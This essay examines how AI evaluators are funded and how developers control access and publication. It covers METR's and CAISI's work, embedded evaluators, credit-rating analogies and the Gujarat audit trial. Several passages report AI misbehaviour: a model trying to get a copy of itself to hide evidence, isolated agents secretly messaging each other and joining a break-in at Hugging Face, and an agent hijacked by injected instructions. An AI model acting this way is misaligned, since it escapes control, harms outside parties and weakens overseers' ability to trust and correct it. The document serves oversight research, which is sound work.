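Delaying publication can protect users while a developer repairs a fault. In July 2025, the US government institute CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a trick that makes an AI agent follow an attacker's instructions. The attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published that September, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the systems the agent had access to and impersonated the user on other websites. Publishing the method in July might have helped such an attacker.

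A delay that serves only to sell early access has no such benefit, and it lets early buyers profit at other people's expense, as in Hirshleifer's example. It can also remove much of the result's value. If a developer replaces its model every six months, a three-month delay halves the time customers have to act on the result.

For sensitive findings, Brundage and colleagues recommend a redacted public report and a full version for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. Starting in 2028, Illinois will similarly require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

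METR has used a related arrangement for a report on the risk that AI agents deliberately cause harm inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see non-public evidence. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could go in the public report but had no editorial control, according to the summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

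Giving a government more information than the public helps only if the government's testers can do their work and officials can act on it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute could not verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and noted that the company had no obligation to listen to the institute. A public summary should therefore list the checks that the evaluator could not complete, which seldom requires revealing a secret.

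### The developer's hold on publication

Evaluators often cannot choose between these release rules, because they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The developer can require confidentiality before testing begins, review the report before publication, and refuse access next time.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 involved all of these pressures. OpenAI gave METR the final model, another version that METR called "railfree", the model's unedited reasoning and accounts of incidents inside the company. METR published its own measurements and described the incidents in general terms. In some incidents, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

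METR could publish any part of its work that relied only on information that had since become public. It found the incidents somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported them, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If METR had drawn an alarming conclusion from the same private records, OpenAI could apparently have used its legal right to stop METR from publishing it. METR still considered it reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets.

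Giving developers the right to block unfavourable evaluations can distort the public record even when every published report is honest. If 20 of 100 evaluations are unfavourable and developers block 10 of them, only 11% of the 90 published reports will be unfavourable, rather than 20%.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR negotiated different terms after an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

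Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they received and what they could publish. They examined more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000.

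OpenAI originally invited the team for two days and provided about 285 selected transcripts for the first two visits. After the team noted gaps in its private reports, OpenAI invited it back and provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues thought this greatly improved their report. An evaluator that can publish the limits of its evidence has some influence even without formal powers, because a developer that wants a convincing report has a reason to fill the gaps.

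OpenAI still chose which questions the team could investigate. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of its own systems, and its plans to prevent a repeat. It could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The team's private report quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it trained the main model involved.

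The public report marks most of these gaps. In a statement at the top, the team says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. This tells readers how much the missing material matters without revealing it, but they have to trust the team.

Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Their admission is evidence that the fear of losing access can influence a report even when the developer doesn't ask for a change.

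A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not agree to it.

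Even with better publication rights, the team could not have been sure its analysis was right. It had so much material and so little time that it relied heavily on AI agents to do the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the team could not rule out that the model had misled them.

### Embedded evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access closer to that of its staff. These evaluators can discover far more than those who test a finished model for a few days, but they also learn far more that the developer will want to keep secret.

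Anthropic made the first agreement. It announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and NPR reported that Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its products to businesses. CNBC (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

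On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic, and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Within a month, three former OpenAI safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, were publicly questioning the company's commitment to that promise. OpenAI had dismissed them around the start of October.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI dismissed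 her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had previously needed this access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported an allegation that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. An internal memo that OpenAI shared with reporters said the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

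The public accounts do not show who is right, because OpenAI has described the violations only in general terms and the former employees rely partly on conversations that outsiders cannot check. Whoever is right, OpenAI's remaining staff may be less willing to talk to evaluators. CNBC quoted a post in which Balesni said that his former colleagues were afraid to speak.

### The contracts of November 2026

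On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Time, scope and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
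| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. METR had weaker protection for GPT-5.6 Sol, because only an informal understanding limited OpenAI's review to confidential information.

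Apollo has less freedom with what it learns from employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to confirm harmless facts, because readers may otherwise suspect it is hiding something harmful. But readers cannot be sure what a refusal means, since OpenAI might also be protecting a trade secret.

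OpenAI also influences what evidence the assessors find. It can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If other employees approach Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem that managers had missed or hidden might therefore stay silent.

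Critics complain mainly that this is not the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

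OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no established standards and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to more employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company also listed source code, training data and unreleased model versions among the resources assessors might receive, depending on the evaluation. That is much more than most outside evaluators have had, but less than an employee can see.

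The narrow scope of the assessments may matter more than the redactions. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed, and thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model.

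## Donors, developers and users as sources of money

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays its staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Private money comes from donors, from users and investors, and from developers. Each source creates different incentives.

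| | Donors | Users and investors | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests? | The evaluator, within any limits donors set | The evaluator, guided by what customers will buy | Largely the developer, by contract |
| Who sees the result? | Usually the public | Customers see the detail, and the public often sees a headline | The developer, and others if the contract allows |
| What happens after bad news? | Donors have no product to protect, but the developer may refuse access next time | Customers may value the warning | The developer may hire someone else |
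| Does the money grow with need? | Only if donors decide to give more | It grows with commercial demand | It grows with developers' budgets and their interest in outside testing |

### Donors

METR is the best-known evaluator that relies on donations. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, according to CNBC. Its contributions in all of 2024 were $13.6 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. If they paid the $71 million over three years, METR would receive about $24 million a year, or 1.7 times its 2024 contributions.

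The sum is still large compared with what METR had asked for. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) said that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. But donations don't necessarily rise with the number of models that need testing. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising somewhat limited METR's hiring, especially because AI companies were raising pay so quickly.

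Donors can let an evaluator choose its own work or pay for something specific. METR can use gifts made through its online donation service without restrictions. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a $500,000 grant to the research group FAR.AI for tests of whether AI systems manipulate people. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The case is an example of a developer acting on unfavorable findings that it had not paid for, though Founders Pledge has an interest in showing that its grants work.

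METR has tightened its rules on whose donations it accepts. Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a leading AI company. Donors who are not employees can still have a financial interest in these companies. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch AI $600,000 in 2025, was an early investor in Anthropic.

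METR refuses developers' money but still depends on their goodwill. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR's need for good relations with the four participating companies affected the project's design. Any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, but it stands by its conclusions.

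### The criticism of donor dependence

A small group of donors supports much of the field. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Its total is about 96% of the money in listed donations for which Epoch gives an amount. METR's published list of supporters is more varied but gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much METR depends on its largest donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences appear on both lists.

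Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the way evaluators are funded is a political weakness, because the donors who support prominent evaluators also support policy organisations that want governments to rely on evaluations. Those organisations are therefore campaigning for something that would bring money and work to groups with the same donors. Opponents of regulation can point to this connection without disputing any test result.

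Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its conflict-of-interest rules that the employees who investigate grants often have close ties to other funders and to the organisations seeking money, so it requires extra disclosure and review from them.

Evaluators have answered such concerns in several ways. Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies. It might estimate how many developers a proposed rule would affect, but it would not say whether lawmakers should adopt it. METR's *Why donate?* says that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps the organization's evaluations trustworthy.

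METR's Frontier Risk Report recommends that the whole industry adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from AI used inside companies. Under its current policy, METR would earn no fees from such assessments, but they could increase its influence and make it more attractive to donors. Apollo Research has a more direct interest because it charges for its work and publicly argues that evaluators should receive fair pay.

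A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false. Other evaluators can rerun a test if they can get the model and the tasks, regardless of who paid for the first run. An evaluator's recommendation that every developer should hire evaluators is harder to check, so the evaluator's interest matters more. None of these sources shows that a donor changed an evaluator's findings.

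Leicht proposes separating the people who carry out evaluations from those who decide when they are necessary. Evaluators would become ordinary, less mission-driven businesses hired by government institutes and civil society groups. But a business that sells evaluations gains directly from a law requiring them. Leicht himself describes the trouble caused when Dan Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047, a failed California AI safety bill, while involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost support because of it.

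Leicht also acknowledges that donors became so important because they kept evaluators operating in the field's early years and paid for tests of future risks that customers would not have bought.

### Users and investors

For-profit evaluators can grow quickly if investors expect a market for their work. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, and its chief executive told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 that year. Leicht argues that commercial demand can often sustain narrow tests like those Vals AI sells.

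Investors' money is temporary, because they expect the business to earn it back. Suppose an evaluator raises $40 million and has 30 employees who cost $400,000 each per year, including their computing. The money would last a little over three years, after which the evaluator would need $12 million a year in sales. It could sell 800 subscriptions to users at $15,000 each, or 30 tests to developers at $400,000 each. Developers are fewer and easier to find, so a company that set out to serve users may end up working for the developers it rates.

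Some commercial raters already sell to both users and developers. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to businesses that use AI and private testing to AI companies, but does not charge for a place on its public leaderboard. Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025, and its customers include developers whose models it ranks. Within four months it reported that its annualised sales had passed $30 million. In January 2026 it raised $150 million from investors at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

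Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, made the same move. Until around 1970, the main agencies sold their ratings to investors, but they then began charging the companies and governments that issued the bonds. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. The free riding that discourages users from buying evaluations may therefore also push evaluators to seek money from developers.

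### Developers

Funding from developers has some advantages, because developers benefit from tests, can afford them, and tend to have budgets that grow with the number and power of their models. A donor who pays for a test that a company would have bought anyway saves the company money and has less to spend elsewhere. To avoid subsidising its partners, Epoch tries to charge them at least as much as industry consultants would. It spends any profit mainly on public research. Epoch has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI and developed mathematics tests with OpenAI.

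Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, which it presents as suitable until the field has developed better arrangements. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly for embedded evaluation because the need was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

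A developer that pays for a test usually has a strong influence on what it covers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, says outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. But it recommends them "where appropriate", which lets the company decide when they are appropriate.

Developers also support evaluators by giving them free access to their models. METR uses this access for general research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. Barnes listed the free access among METR's conflicting incentives.

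The computing credits that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack were worth about $400,000. With enough donations, an evaluator could pay for that much computing to work on public models. But access to an unreleased model requires the developer's agreement, so donors cannot replace it if the developer stops cooperating.

### How fees lead to favourable ratings

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled what can go wrong when the organisation being rated pays for the rating. They wrote after investors had lost heavily on top-rated mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008. In the model, a rating agency may exaggerate quality to win business, an issuer can buy only the ratings it likes, and some investors take ratings at face value.

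Applied to AI in simplified form, an evaluator that has found a serious fault earns more by hiding it if

a × G > p × R

where a is the share of buyers who trust the rating without question, G is what a favourable rating would be worth to the developer if every buyer trusted it, p is the chance that the fault later becomes known, and R is the future profit the evaluator would then lose. The left side is the most that the developer would pay for the favourable rating.

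Suppose G is $1 million and R is $2 million. If 30% of buyers are trusting, the developer will pay up to $300,000, and hiding the fault is profitable if the chance of discovery is below 15%. If 80% are trusting, that threshold rises to 40%. Careful buyers therefore protect others as well as themselves, because they reduce the value of a dishonest rating.

Bolton and colleagues found that rating agencies are more likely to inflate ratings during a boom, when more investors trust ratings and failures are less likely to expose a bad one. A fast-growing AI market may also bring in many inexperienced customers. But growth also gives an evaluator more future business to lose, which would raise R.

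A developer can mislead users by publishing only the best of several reports, even if every evaluator is honest. If each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a fault and their errors are independent, a developer that hires five has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report on a faulty system.

In Bolton and colleagues' model, more competition between credit rating agencies can make the market work less well, because issuers have more opportunities to shop for a good rating. A second AI evaluator with a different method is still useful, as long as the developer cannot suppress its report. Bolton and colleagues considered making issuers pay before an agency decided on a rating. This would remove the agency's reward for a favourable result, but issuers could still hide bad ratings unless agencies had to publish them all.

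The credit rating agency Moody's began charging issuers of corporate bonds for ratings in 1970, but its competitor Standard & Poor's did not do so until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings on average while it alone was charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's started charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This suggests that the source of payment affected the ratings, though it does not show which ratings were more accurate.

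### When reputation restrains an evaluator

Defenders of the developer-pays model reply that an evaluator's approval is worth buying only if people believe it, so an evaluator that sells favourable verdicts will eventually lose its customers. This argument holds when p and R in the formula are large.

Suppose the fault makes a customer-service system give wrong refunds, and customers have a 60% chance of discovering it within a year. If R is $2 million, hiding the fault would cost the evaluator $1.2 million on average. The developer would pay only $1 million even if every buyer were trusting, so the evaluator does better by reporting the fault. But reputation gives little protection when mistakes rarely come to light. If the fault instead creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would expose the error, the expected loss is only $20,000.

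Competition can also make reputation a weaker check on evaluators by reducing the profit they expect from future work. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, a third large credit rating agency. As Fitch's market share rose, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

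An evaluator also has a reputation among developers, who may value different qualities than users do. An unfavourable report might convince users that the evaluator is honest but lead developers to avoid it. Venkatasubramanian asked what would happen to an auditor after such a report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

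Losing a client is serious when there are so few. An evaluator with five equal clients would lose 20% of its income by offending one of them. An evaluator with a hundred would lose only 1%, and could more easily replace the client.

### A simulated conflict of interest

Dave and colleagues used their simulated AI market to study an evaluator paid by developers. Developers could pay for up to ten attempts in each round of testing and keep the best score. Those that paid also got early information about how new benchmarks would weight different abilities. Two developers with rich parent companies received an allowance large enough for 40 attempts, and two others received nothing extra.

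Dave and colleagues tested this with only two pairs of simulations in which language models made the main decisions. Each pair compared a market with the conflict of interest to one without it. They also ran 30 simulations that used simple rules instead of language models.

The conflict widened the average gap between benchmark scores and users' satisfaction in both language-model pairs, by 0.011 and 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. If chance alone were equally likely to widen or narrow the gap, it would widen in both pairs a quarter of the time. Developers also spent a smaller share of their budgets on safety, by about one percentage point on average.

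The two kinds of simulation gave opposite results on whether the conflict helped large developers. Market concentration, measured as the sum of squared market shares, rose by 0.041 in the rule-based runs but fell by an average of 0.029 in the language-model runs. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the 0.041 rise about one time in five. Dave and colleagues say that neither effect is established.

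The simulation also leaves out much of what Bolton and colleagues studied. Its evaluator sells extra attempts and early information, but never softens a report to keep a client. It has no competitors, and its track record does not affect how much users trust it. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether reputation would keep a real evaluator honest.

### Minimum conditions on access, pay and recusal

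Evaluators have tried to limit these conflicts through common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, published one such set, AEF-1, in 2025. According to Dave and colleagues, its minimum conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and the recusal of people with a conflict of interest.

Rules on evaluators' pay should also cover their access, because a developer can influence a result through either. A developer that pays a fair fee but allows too little time may get a clean report only because the evaluator couldn't find the fault in time. If a group of evaluators all insist on the same minimum terms, a developer gains less by looking among them for one that will accept worse, though it can still hire an evaluator outside the group.

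Under its own policy, Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It also takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so a developer cannot reward it outside the contract. Anyone considered to have a financial interest in a developer takes no part in evaluating that developer.

Banning developers from tying an evaluator's pay to its findings does not remove the evaluator's fear of losing the next contract. Suppose a developer pays $500,000 a year whatever the evaluator finds, but renews the contract 90% of the time after a good report and only 60% of the time after a bad one. A bad report then lowers the evaluator's expected income for the following year by $150,000 compared with a good one. A three-year contract that the developer could not cancel would postpone this loss, but the evaluator would still have to consider renewal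 in the final year.

Recusing individuals also doesn't remove conflicts created by an organisation's own investments. Epoch holds some semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio. The resulting conflict may be small. If an evaluator had $10 million invested, with 5% of it in one developer's parent company, it would lose $10,000 if its report cut the share price by 2%. Fees and access probably matter much more.

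### The Gujarat experiment

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more thorough reform. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

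They studied 473 plants over two years and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which worked like this:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent technical staff returned to some of the plants and repeated a random sample of the measurements.
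4. In the second year, auditors earned more if the repeated measurements showed that their own had been accurate.

At the other plants, which kept the old system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

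Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully for plants in the new one. They therefore already knew how to measure pollution properly, but the old system gave them a reason not to.

The plants in the new system also reduced their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Assuming a normal distribution, this would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties.

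The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. The plants would have had much less reason to clean up if nobody could act on honest reports.

### A market with few developers and few evaluators

Central payment would transfer to AI more easily than any other part of the Gujarat system. It can work in a small market, because a fund can pay evaluators whether there are five developers or five hundred. The fund must also prevent evaluators from earning other money from the developers they evaluate, because an evaluator that receives a fixed fee but hopes for a larger consulting contract still has a reason to please the developer.

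Random assignment can work even with few evaluators, since a draw between two prevents a developer from choosing the more lenient one. But a biology specialist cannot replace an expert on cyberattacks, and recusals could leave only one qualified candidate. Developers would also have to show their most valuable secrets to an organisation they had not chosen. Every evaluator in the draw would therefore need good security, which would exclude some smaller ones.

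Re-checking is less informative when there are few evaluations. In Gujarat, the researchers could compare hundreds of measurements and see that readings clustered just below the limit. Repeating two AI evaluations out of ten, as in the earlier audit example, could not reveal a pattern like that. Partly repeating all ten would be better, but would cost $1 million at $100,000 each.

Pollution is also easier to remeasure than risk. A second team can repeat a capability test if the developer keeps the same version of the model available, but experts may honestly disagree about whether the result shows a danger. One way to check their judgement would be to include a model with a deliberately introduced fault among those they evaluate, without telling them which one it is. This could reveal weak methods as well as careless evaluators. However, preparing the model would be expensive, a realistic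 dangerous fault could itself cause harm, and evaluators in such a small field might recognise the test.

A central fund would not stop evaluators' staff from hoping for a job at a developer. Gujarat's auditors could find other clients among hundreds of plants, but AI evaluators deal with only a handful of companies, which are also some of the best-paying employers in their field. Requiring staff to wait before joining a company they had assessed would reduce this conflict of interest, but it would also make hiring harder for non-profits that already struggle to match developers' pay.

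Changing who pays evaluators does not end their dependence on AI developers if developers can refuse them access. Like auditors in the new Gujarat system, METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses, but its need for their cooperation still influenced its 2026 project. AI developers can usually refuse to admit evaluators, whereas the law required Gujarat's plants to admit their auditors.

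## Government evaluators, levies and legal duties

Unlike donors and customers, governments can compel developers to admit evaluators. They can also require testing and publication, and collect money from people who would otherwise benefit from evaluations without paying for them.

| Remedy | Failure it corrects | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Testing paid for by taxes | Free riding by users | Developers can still refuse access |
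| A levy on developers, paid into a common pool | Free riding, and evaluators' dependence on the developers they test | Somebody has to set the levy and run the pool |
| A duty to be audited | Too little testing | Developers may pick lenient auditors |
| A duty to publish | Too little disclosure | Developers may test less, to avoid bad news |

Tax funding comes closest to meeting Samuelson's condition, because a government can weigh the cost of a test against its value to everyone, including people who have never bought an AI system.

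### Government institutes

The British government announced an initial £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June 2026 that Congress had never formally authorised the institute's American counterpart, CAISI.

The draft bill would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have had to vote separately to provide the money. That is about 30 cents a year per American, close to the 20 cents each outsider would have paid in the earlier example of a test for dangerous capabilities. At $250,000 per employee including overheads, 250 staff would cost $62.5 million a year, leaving $37.5 million for computing, human baselines and contractors.

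However, both institutes rely on agreements with developers for access, whatever their funding. In an executive order issued the same week as the draft bill, the White House asked for early access to models. The UK institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5, which shows how little a public budget helps when the developer controls what testers see.

Public money also does not guarantee publication. CAISI found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, but the public learned about them two months later, from OpenAI. The delay had a good reason, but an institute that relies on a developer's goodwill also has a reason to keep quiet about findings that would embarrass that developer. A taxpayer-funded test benefits the public only if the institute publishes the result or an official acts on it.

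Two American proposals would require developers to give government evaluators access to their systems. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers that use more than a set amount of computing power submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's planned National AI Charter Act would go further by requiring tests of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and allowing federal inspectors to order emergency shutdowns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

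### Which tests governments should run

Government testers charge developers no fees, can work with classified information and don't depend on developers for future contracts. But a government also buys AI systems and may want its own country's developers to beat foreign competitors. It may also hire slowly and pay less than the companies it tests. If it became the only tester, one flawed method could mislead everyone who relies on its results.

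Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for a sensible division of labour by comparing nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, mostly American. They found that public bodies do more of the work under four conditions:

- The information involved is sensitive.
- Checking a company's claims is expensive.
- The risks are poorly understood.
- An accident could badly harm outsiders.

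In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. Public bodies tend to be more involved when a few companies dominate the market.

Leading AI models meet all four conditions, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private evaluators could handle audits of a developer's management and security, as well as tests that only require asking the model questions. A large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees, though Stein and colleagues call their staffing estimates rough. They did not measure whether the nine systems work well, so the comparison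 shows what governments usually do rather than what prevents accidents.

One organisation can write a test and another can run it. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways to develop a test: a government can write it, work with a contractor, give a grant to an outside group, or leave the job to an AI company. They propose nine criteria and apply them in two steps to find developers that are both capable and suitable. For example, an AI company might be best able to write a test of its own model's hidden reasoning, but its conflict of interest could make it unsuitable. A test that relied on classified knowledge of pathogens would be better suited to a government working with a vetted contractor.

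### A levy on developers

A levy could pay for evaluation without using general taxes or leaving each developer to hire its own evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common AI Assessment Fund. Their proposal is inspired by Germany's technical inspection associations, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a group to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

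The largest AI companies would provide most of the money, each contributing perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie calculated that this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Donors could add to the fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and supply the first money, but an independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

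The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. To qualify, an evaluator would need good security and a record of finding faults in AI systems. The fund would rotate evaluators off a company after a set period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

Suppose five developers contribute at the proposed rate.

| Developer | AI capital spending | Contribution |
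|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $50 million |
| B | $60 billion | $30 million |
| C | $40 billion | $20 million |
| D | $30 billion | $15 million |
| E | $20 billion | $10 million |
| Total | $250 billion | $125 million |

If administration takes a tenth, the fund has $112.5 million to spend. It could commission ten kinds of capability test and have two evaluators each build their own version of every test. At the costs used earlier, building all 20 versions would take $12 million, and arranging access for each evaluator with each developer would take another $4 million. Running every version on four models from each developer would cost $24 million. The total of $40 million would leave $72.5 million for safety reviews, repeat checks and long investigations. But if the cost of running the tests rose tenfold, as it might for long agent tasks, the total would be $256 million, more than twice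 the fund's budget.

Developers would also argue about what counts as capital spending. Some AI companies rent most of their computing from cloud providers, so a levy on the equipment a company buys would charge the provider instead of the developer. A levy on all computing used for AI, owned or rented, would be fairer, although the fund would need to avoid charging twice for the same machines. Either levy would collect little from a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply.

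The fund would also have to decide what to pay evaluators. It could follow the Gujarat trial and set a fixed fee that covers careful work.

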